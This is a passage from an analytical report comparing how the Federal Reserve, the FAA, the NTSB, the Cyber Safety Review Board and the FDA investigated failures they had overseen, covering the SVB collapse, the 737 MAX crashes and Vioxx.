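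The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised SVB through its regional bank in San Francisco. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. The reviews agree on most of the facts about the bank and all criticise its supervision, but they differ on why supervisors did not get the bank to fix the problems they had found.

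| Review | Who chose the author | Access | Supervisors | SVB's managers | Deregulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, April 2023 | Vice Chair Michael Barr led it, using Fed staff | Internal files and staff interviews, over less than seven weeks | Acted without enough force or urgency | Managed the bank's risks badly | A contributing cause |
| Fed inspector general, September 2023 | The law assigned it to this office, whose head the Fed chair appoints | Legal right to Fed records | Did not keep pace with SVB's growth | Managed the bank's risks badly | A contributing cause |
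| Government Accountability Office (GAO), March 2024 | Congress's own audit office | Legal right to supervisory records | Too slow to escalate | Managed the bank's risks badly | Not explicitly blamed |
| Starling, interim findings from September 2026 | Vice Chair Michelle Bowman hired the firm | Fed staff and some SVB directors; several former Fed staff refused | Knew, or should have known, by March 2022 | Too few skilled risk staff, according to Fed examiners | Not the cause of supervisory delays |

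### The Fed's review of itself

Barr had been the Fed's vice chair for supervision since July 2022, so he was investigating a failure that happened partly during his tenure. Kevin Stiroh, the Fed's senior adviser on regulation, compiled the report. It was frank about supervision. For example, staff had begun work on an enforcement agreement with SVB in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* reports that Barr also blamed the 2019 loosening of the rules and a shift in attitudes to supervision under his predecessor, Randal Quarles.

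Bowman (2023), then a Fed governor, objected in *Responsive and Responsible Bank Regulation and Supervision* that the Fed's own supervision staff had prepared the review quickly and with a limited scope, relying on a few interviews with unnamed people. She added that it was the work of one Board member and that the others had no chance to contribute to it or read it before publication. She called for an independent third party to redo the review.

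Much of this is hard to dispute. The preface to Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges that the review was done in a "compressed time frame", from 13 March to 28 April, and that longer work might lead to different conclusions. But the report left out at least one awkward fact, that SVB's chief executive had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, complained about the omission in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Including the fact would have taken one sentence, and it is the kind of fact a supervisor reviewing itself might prefer to leave out.

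The Fed did, however, release many supervisory documents on SVB that it would normally have kept confidential. Critics could therefore check Barr's conclusions against the evidence, which they could not do with the FSA's 298-word statement on RBS.

The inspector general's material loss review followed on 25 September 2023. It largely matched Barr's review, according to American Banker's *Bowman doubles down on call for outside review of SVB failure*. Less than a week later, Bowman repeated her call for an outside review. The agreement between the two reviews partly addresses her complaint about impartiality, because the inspector general did not report to Barr. But both reviews drew on the same Fed files and staff, which makes their agreement weaker support than two separate investigations would normally provide.

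The GAO's March 2024 report also covered Signature Bank, a New York lender that failed two days after SVB. The report focused on how supervisors move from finding a problem to forcing a bank to fix it, and recommended that the Fed write clearer rules on when examiners should escalate.

### The review that Bowman commissioned

At her confirmation hearing, Bowman promised senators an outside review. She took over Barr's post in 2025, and in March 2026 she told Fox Business that the Fed had just hired someone to conduct the review (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). The Fed chose Starling, a consultancy that sells risk management software based on behavioural science. On its web page *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed repeats Bowman's criticisms of the 2023 report and says that the passage of time allows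 a more objective judgement.

The work was also harder because some employees had left the Fed by then. Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, told American Banker that between two and nine former Fed employees had declined to take part. A consultant has no power over people who have left, unlike an inspector general investigating current staff. Scott did speak to several of SVB's independent directors, whose account he thought the earlier reviews had neglected.

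Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced the first results in London on 18 September and said that supervisory staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022. Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reports that Starling blamed a long-standing culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, made worse by confusion over who could decide. This resembles Leaver's model, in which a less able regulator avoids the decision that could expose her. Starling also rejected the popular theory that social media caused the run, because 96% of the relevant posts appeared after the bank's failure had become inevitable.

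The Fed responded by requiring monthly reports to its supervision leaders on any matter where examiners were unsure whether to act. That should help, because an examiner who stays quiet about a doubt will now be leaving it out of a written report.

But the Fed did not release the full report with the speech, and Starling said it could not share it without permission from its client, the overseer under review. The public had to rely on a summary by the official who had commissioned the work. Some outside experts saw the report early. Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access* reported that in October Warren asked the Fed who had authorised this and how it had picked them. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) found that this first report mainly assessed the conclusions of the three government reviews.

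### The quarrel over deregulation

In a February 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren and two other senators accused Bowman of using public money to shift blame for SVB's failure away from policies she had supported (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and has long argued for stricter bank rules. Bowman had voted for the Fed's 2019 "tailoring rule," which loosened requirements for banks with assets of $50 billion to $250 billion, a range that later included SVB. A 2018 law had required the Fed to tailor its rules to the size of each bank.

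Warren's next letter, which the Senate Banking Committee posted in June, concerned Starling's links to Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes. He had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision published in April 2026, while the firm was working on SVB. In July, Warren asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate the contract, in a letter the committee also posted. She cited press reports that Starling had struggled to get documents, had asked for more time and wanted the Fed to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it. She also complained that the Fed had not explained how it chose the firm.

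Starling's September findings cleared both the tailoring law and Quarles. Warren called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Bowman had anticipated this criticism, saying the review was about learning lessons, not assigning blame.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Bowman announced a finding that tailoring did not cause the delays in supervisory action. Barr's report had claimed that it did, but also that tailoring left a bank like SVB under weaker rules. Examiners can enforce only the rules that exist, however promptly they act, so a finding about delays does not settle whether stricter rules would have left SVB with more capital and cash. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, addresses that question and concludes that the old rules would not have prevented the collapse.

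In discussing the delays, Barr's team and Starling both describe examiners as too cautious. Barr's team wrote that staff felt a need to gather "more evidence than in the past", which implies that they had become more cautious, whereas Starling calls the caution long-standing. The Fed could test these explanations by comparing how long its examiners took to go from a finding to enforcement at similar banks before and after 2018. Barr's explanation would gain support if the delays grew, and Starling's if they stayed the same.

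Bowman's argument about dates is weaker. She pointed out that Quarles stepped down as vice chair in October 2021, before SVB's vulnerabilities were most apparent. But the rule he championed stayed in force after he left, and a change in culture can outlast the person who made it. Some of the problems were also visible earlier. In interviews with Starling quoted by McMurray in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, an examiner on the Fed's 2021 review of SVB's liquidity recalled finding weaknesses in every area the team looked at.

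Both vice chairs produced or commissioned a review whose conclusions suited them. Barr's supported tighter rules that he already favoured, and Bowman had said in 2023 that she had seen no compelling evidence for blaming deregulation. Barr's review is less suspect, because he published the documents behind it and an inspector general he did not control came to similar conclusions. Warren has not shown that Quarles influenced Starling's work on SVB, but the Fed's secrecy about the contract and the first report made her suspicion reasonable. The GAO had the least at stake, and its findings do not fully support either side. Warren's own July letter cites only two of the three government reviews as explicitly blaming deregulation, and the GAO's is not one of them.

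Starling's second report, issued as a public draft on 30 November 2026, somewhat changed the account of what the supervisors did. In September, Bowman had said that they failed to act. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), she now told Congress that they had taken substantial action, but that it did not resolve the bank's vulnerabilities. Starling attributed this to divided authority between the Fed's Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. People who had held or filled in for the vice chair's job disagreed about its powers. Three described an executive role, and one a role within a federation. The interviews for the report included 16 San Francisco Fed employees, some of whom criticised the skills of SVB's risk staff. Their criticism may well have been right, but they were supervisors explaining a failure that happened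 under their own supervision.

CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, says that Starling plans four reports and expects to publish the last in early 2027, followed by an independent expert assessment and policy recommendations. In 2023 Bowman complained that reforms were taking shape before anyone had properly established what went wrong. She has since begun restructuring the Fed's supervision division and cutting it by about 30%, without waiting for Starling to finish.

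## Aviation: delegated certification and a separate accident investigator

In American aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the examining, whereas the Federal Reserve sent its own examiners into Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before any airline can fly it, and each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets approved companies do part of this work in its name. Boeing has a unit of engineers, known as authorised representatives, who are paid by Boeing but act for the FAA when they check whether a Boeing system meets the rules.

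The main reasons for this delegation are workload and expertise. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. The people who best understand a new flight computer tend to work for the company that designed it. FAA (2026) adds that delegation leaves inspectors more time to look for risks earlier in the manufacturing process.

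When a delegated check turns out to be wrong, the FAA still answers for the certificate. If it admits that the check was poor, it also has to explain why it trusted the checker and accepted the result, so it has a reason to defend work it didn't do. It may also know less about the error than a bank supervisor would, because much of the evidence is in the company's files. In its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received nearly 550,000 pages from Boeing and about 42,000 from the FAA (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Slow disclosure by the FAA explains part of the gap, since the agency had told the committee that a search for two key terms turned up 592,915 emails.

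The representatives have divided loyalties. Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, and 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure". Nearly all knew how to report it, but 29% worried about the consequences of doing so. In a survey in late 2019, 54% of FAA staff in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

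The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their placement made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor shows it pointing too high. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

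Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's authorised representatives agreed.

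Representatives also had safety information that never reached the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2016 another representative asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down, and no one pursued the question further. The committee accepted that failing to tell the FAA did not always break its rules.

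In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing never repeated its failure analysis for the stronger version, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

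The FAA can fairly say that Boeing misled it. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. But the FAA also failed to put together the information it had. A panel of international regulators, quoted by the committee, found that disconnected groups had received details of MCAS in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models.

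### Fifteen more crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to unwanted nose-down movements but did not mention MCAS.

The FAA's draft of the directive named MCAS, but the agency deleted the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to follow a standard procedure rather than diagnose MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system and that the warning signs differed from those the standard procedure assumed. The name was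 missing from the manual only because the FAA had let Boeing remove it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked for information.

In early December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life. The committee gives that life as 30 years and the predicted death toll as more than 2,900. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the life as about 45 years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

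The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. A rough calculation suggests why that could have seemed acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 accidents is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. An average of nearly 400 aircraft would have been in service over the eight months to the end of July, or about 260 aircraft-years, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was around 3%.

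That figure depends heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. If ten in 100 did, the chance would rise to about one in four. Experience so far gave little support for that assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and recovered only after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them which switches to use.

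The sources also disagree about whether the estimate accounted for the emergency directive. The committee says it did, but Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) describes it as the risk without any FAA intervention. The difference affects how to judge Dickson's defence, reported by Aerospace America, that the agency had thought the directive was enough for the time being. The true risk may have been lower than the estimate of 15 accidents implied if that figure left the directive out, but if the directive was included, the FAA was relying on a precaution that its own staff had found inadequate over the long term.

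On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS.

### What the FAA told the public

| Date | Inside the FAA | Outside the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | Had deleted MCAS from the draft directive | Published a directive that named neither MCAS nor Lion Air |
| 11 December 2018 | A review board in Seattle considered the estimate of 15 accidents | Did not publish it; the House committee released it exactly a year later |
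| February 2019 | Drafted a review that found no breach of the rules in the certification of MCAS | Its safety chief, Ali Bahrami, told two congressmen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off" |
| 12 March 2019 | Had held the estimate for three months, and Boeing's fix was still unfinished | Elwell said a review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |

Regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had already grounded the 737 MAX when Elwell made his statement. The FAA followed on 13 March, after Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths were similar and that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to operate.

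Elwell's statement was narrowly defensible, because the FAA did not yet have the Ethiopian flight recorder. But he also said the review had shown "no systemic performance issues", which is hard to reconcile with an internal forecast of a fatal crash every two or three years. At the December 2019 hearing, Dickson said the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the forecast. In written answers afterwards, he acknowledged the agency had known that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS and had already decided the design had to change.

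Bahrami told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. If so, his "one-off" remark may have been sincere, but it would also mean that the head of aviation safety did not know his agency's main forecast about the aircraft. The FAA refused to tell the committee who had seen the estimate.

The FAA's draft review of its own work on MCAS has the same weakness as the FSA's report on RBS. The FAA checked whether anyone had broken the rules and found no "noncompliance", although the rules themselves and its acceptance of Boeing's assumptions were a large part of the problem. It never finished the review, saying the second crash had overtaken it. It also refused to give the committee a copy, saying the review was a draft, and instead let staff read it remotely.

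The agency did make some admissions. At a hearing in May 2019, Elwell accepted that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical. Dickson told Congress that certification should consider how an aircraft's systems and crew interact instead of checking items one by one.

Both parties criticised the FAA's candour. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by the Republican Roger Wicker, found that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

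### The reform law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, which would have covered MCAS. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties. Before delegating the approval of a critical design feature, the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

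These changes should help the FAA know more about what it certifies, but they do much less to make it explain what it missed. DOT's inspector general made 14 further recommendations in a 2021 report, and the FAA accepted all of them. But the inspector general also said it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight of Boeing's representatives could identify serious safety concerns in the future.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing them, according to an inspector general's audit cited in a Senate Commerce Committee document. Five months later, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Aviación al Día's *FAA Extends Program Allowing Boeing to Perform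 Certain Tasks* (2025) reports that Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, acknowledged that its oversight had been too lenient. His admission was more direct than any the agency had made between the two MAX crashes.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. From September it also let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA returned all of this work to Boeing, saying that eight months of data showed comparable production quality findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

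Alternating weeks makes sense because both sets of checkers see similar aircraft from the same factory. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and similar results could mean that both were missing the same faults. A back-check, in which FAA inspectors re-examined aircraft that Boeing had just passed, would show more directly how often the first check was wrong. The trial also covered only the last stage of production, so it could not have tested how Boeing's representatives handle a new design, which is where they failed with MCAS.

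The FAA has widened the programme. A revised order lets approved companies handle some certification of pilots and other aviation staff, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association.

### An investigator with no certificates to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rather than the FAA, makes the final judgment on the FAA's part in an accident on American soil. Proposals for an AI accident investigator often use the board as a model. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They cannot write aviation rules, certify aircraft or fine airlines, so they have no earlier approval of their own to defend when an aircraft crashes.

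The board can demand documents and testimony, including from the FAA. It votes in a public meeting on the probable cause of a major accident and publishes the evidence behind its report. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and publicly explain any refusal. The board then grades the reply and tracks what the agency does.

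The NTSB also depends on the expertise of the organisations it investigates. Under its party system, the FAA, the manufacturer, the airline and the unions supply specialists to help establish the facts. The FAA is always a party to aviation inquiries, and its staff can influence which technical questions investigators pursue. A manufacturer facing lawsuits has an obvious interest in the answers. The board limits the risk of bias by excluding lawyers and insurers and by writing the analysis itself. Parties may submit proposed conclusions, which the board publishes. Delegated certification relies on company experts for similar reasons, but the company's employees also make the finding.

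Candid findings do not guarantee reform. After battery fires on the 787 in 2013, the NTSB criticised inadequate testing, weak assumptions and lax FAA oversight of Boeing. The House committee saw striking parallels between these failures and those on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified more than two years after the NTSB's report. Because the MAX crashes happened abroad, Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities led the investigations, though the NTSB recommended changes to the assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

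### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article in a pilots' union magazine, ranks the inquiry among the most complex in the history of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board still reached its conclusions on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the collision.

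The board put the FAA first in its finding of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to regularly review the route and the available data, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce collision risk, according to AIN (2026). The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, as FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also attributes failures in safety oversight and risk management to the Army.

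The "available data" were the most damaging part for the FAA. In its preliminary report in March 2025, the board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That threshold is wide for busy airspace, and many of those encounters may have been routine. But in 85 cases, about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

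The FAA had never compiled the data on these near misses in a way that forced it to act, so it did not have to lie about them. Nobody had died, so no outside investigator had asked for the total. The NTSB's inquiries mostly begin with an accident, so they usually come too late to help with near misses like these. Once the NTSB had the data, it moved quickly. Six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA closed that stretch within days.

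The final report made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others. One of the main ones is that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. The FAA can decline to require this equipment, as it did when the board made similar requests before the collision.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to copy part of this model for computer security. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts, within the Department of Homeland Security. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists its inquiries into a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 theft of emails from Microsoft's servers. The board published its findings, but its authority came from an executive order and it could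 not compel anyone to give evidence.

The board was also poorly placed to examine its own department, Homeland Security, which helps defend federal networks. President Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, including the department itself. The department instead assigned it Log4j, a software flaw that hackers were still exploiting, and the board never held a full inquiry into SolarWinds. The continuing attacks were a reason to start with Log4j, but the choice also spared the department a public account of what it had missed.

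In late 2024 the board began to investigate how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. In a memo quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), he cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply.

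The order stopped an inquiry that was already under way, though it did not single out the cyber board, and a new administration may reasonably want its own advisers. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), former board member Katie Moussouris said that any new members would probably have to start from scratch. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a Columbia University computer scientist who had sat on another of the department's committees predicted that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

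The NTSB is also exposed to such pressure, and the White House removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But the remaining members had the legal duty, staff and powers to finish the Washington inquiry, and eight months later they named the FAA's failures as a cause of the collision.

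## Medicines: the office that approves a drug and the evidence against it

In 2004, the office at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that approved a drug also decided what to do if the drug later seemed to be harming people. The United States had no separate investigator for drugs, as it did for aviation accidents.

An approval is a judgement that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The drug doesn't change afterwards, so if the FDA withdraws it or adds a severe warning, people naturally ask whether the approval was a mistake. The most prominent kind is a "black box" warning, which appears in a border at the top of the drug's prescribing information. Often the approval was not a mistake. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand patients at most, too few to reveal a harm that strikes one in ten thousand, so the agency may have learned of the harm only later. But outsiders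 can't easily tell whether the reviewers judged badly or couldn't have known, and the reviewers have reason to fear being blamed.

### Two offices of unequal power

The FDA's Office of New Drugs reviewed applications, while its Office of Drug Safety studied medicines already on sale. The safety office could recommend a warning or a withdrawal but could not impose either. At a hearing in November 2004, transcribed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, confirmed that her office made the final decisions. The safety office had gone more than a year without a permanent director.

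The main witness against the FDA was David Graham, a scientist who had worked on drug safety there for 20 years. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) said that having the same office approve a drug and judge the evidence against it was an inherent conflict of interest. In his experience, reviewers regarded a drug they had approved as their own child and responded to evidence against it with denial.

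In 2004, only the office that approved a drug had a say in whether to remove it. There are reasonable arguments for involving that office. Its reviewers know the trial data best, and somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefit. An office that earned credit only for finding dangers might be too quick to remove a drug that helps most of the people who take it. But these are arguments for giving both offices a say.

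### Vioxx, from approval to warning

Merck designed Vioxx to relieve arthritis pain without the ulcers and stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. Because of that promise, the FDA gave it a fast six-month review and approved it in May 1999.

Merck's application covered more than 5,000 patients, but only about 750 had taken the usual doses for a year or longer. The FDA's medical reviewer noticed that in the six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, three times the rate on a placebo (1 of 412). But with only 13 events, the placebo group would have one or none nearly a quarter of the time even if Vioxx had no effect. She concluded that the FDA would need a larger database to settle whether Vioxx raised the risk. The agency approved the drug without requiring a trial designed to answer that question, and Kweder later explained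 that large trials were already running and that any of them would reveal heart attacks.

One of these, called VIGOR, compared a high dose of Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems but five times as many heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, calculated that 1,000 such patients taking Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would have 24 fewer gut problems, about eight of them serious, but six more heart attacks. Around a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, whereas people usually recover from the gut problems.

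VIGOR had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had done no damage. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA received the results in June 2000 and discussed them at a public meeting of outside advisers in February 2001. That September it sent Merck a letter calling the company's claim of a favourable heart safety record "simply incomprehensible". But the label, which doctors were far more likely to read, did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the data. Even then the information appeared under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings", and there was no black-box warning.

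Kweder accepted that the change had taken much longer than usual, and said the FDA had been gathering more data from Merck in the meantime. She thought the choice of heading mattered little to doctors. The FDA also had no legal power to order new wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher who had lectured for Merck, told senators that the negotiated label included reassuring heart data from trials in Alzheimer's patients but left out that patients on Vioxx in those trials had died at almost twice the rate of those on placebo.

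### A study that contradicted FDA policy

Graham began his own study after VIGOR, and it took nearly three years. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation in California, and used its records to compare the drugs taken by members who had heart attacks with those taken by similar members who had not. Compared with Celebrex, a rival drug, high-dose Vioxx was associated with 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and ordinary doses with 1.5 times the risk.

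On 11 August 2004 Graham gave his supervisors a draft poster for a conference in Bordeaux. It concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose at all. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting. In one email, the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing the conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose.

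In its written account to the Senate Finance Committee, the FDA described an ordinary scientific review. It said colleagues questioned the study's design and statistics, and pointed out that the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days. Graham then, by its account, revised his conclusions "voluntarily". According to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*, his supervisors considered the results "too preliminary" and recommended either having them peer reviewed first or including an alternative FDA opinion in the presentation.

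A good scientific employer should ask questions about method. The email is harder to defend, because the FDA's plans had no bearing on whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. If safety staff may publish only findings that fit current policy, they can never show that the policy is wrong.

Graham presented the poster in late August with a disclaimer. By his account, senior managers from both offices agreed on 22 September that Vioxx posed no outstanding safety problem, and one of them called his study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

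Graham and the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, described how the FDA had also suppressed the work of another safety reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, that year. Mosholder had concluded that most of the newer antidepressants were unsuitable for children. The agency later put a black box warning on these drugs.

Merck acted because of the APPROVe trial, in which patients on an ordinary dose of Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. Kweder overstated the FDA's role when telling senators that the finding came from the agency's "vigilance in requiring" long-term trials. Merck was running APPROVe to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, which would have given the company a new use to sell the drug for. The FDA deserves some credit, because Merck had discussed with it a plan to analyse heart problems across three such trials. But two of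 the three had already begun, and nobody had started a trial mainly to answer the question that an FDA reviewer had raised in 1999.

### How many heart attacks?

No doctor can tell whether Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack, so anyone who wants a national total has to calculate it:

excess cases = N × r × (RR − 1)

Here N is the number of patient-years of use, r is the rate of heart attacks users would have had without the drug, and RR is the relative risk, which is the rate with the drug divided by r. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 10 per 1,000 patient-years. A million patient-years of use would then cause 5,000 extra heart attacks if the relative risk were 1.5, and 10,000 if it were 2.

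Graham estimated from the relative risks in the Kaiser study that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he estimated between 88,000 and 139,000. He thought 30% to 40% of these patients had probably died. *The Lancet* published the Kaiser study in early 2005, with a range almost identical to his higher estimate.

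Each estimate has weaknesses. Kaiser's patients were not randomly assigned to a drug, so those on Vioxx may already have been at higher risk. But if Celebrex also harms the heart, the lower figure is too low. VIGOR tested at least twice the usual dose, which raises the estimate, but it excluded many of the people most at risk. In one later study, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of serious cardiovascular disease.

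Kweder replied that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model, and that the two groups in VIGOR had died at equal rates. Graham's range was indeed an estimate, and its width shows how much it depends on the model's assumptions. But VIGOR recorded only about 24 heart attacks in all, far too few to rule out a difference in deaths from heart attacks. Kweder's better point was that the Kaiser study found a similar risk for ordinary doses of Vioxx and for two older painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac, which complicates any claim about Vioxx alone.

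Graham's criticism of the FDA's standard of proof was less sound. He compared a drug with a pistol that has 100 chambers, and said the agency would call it unloaded unless at least 95 held bullets. A result that reaches 95% significance is one that chance would rarely produce if the drug were harmless, but Graham treated it as a 95% probability that the drug is harmful. He was still right about the practical consequence, because insisting on that standard before acting favours the drug whenever the studies are small.

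Some of the FDA's response was personal. The night before the hearing, its acting head, Lester Crawford, called Graham a maverick who did not follow agency protocols, and Grassley accused Crawford of trying to intimidate a witness. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the acting director of the drug centre dismissed Graham's research as "junk science". When Baucus asked Kweder what she had learned from Vioxx, she said it had shown her the challenge of communicating with the public, but did not mention the approval or the slow label change.

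### Approvals just before a deadline

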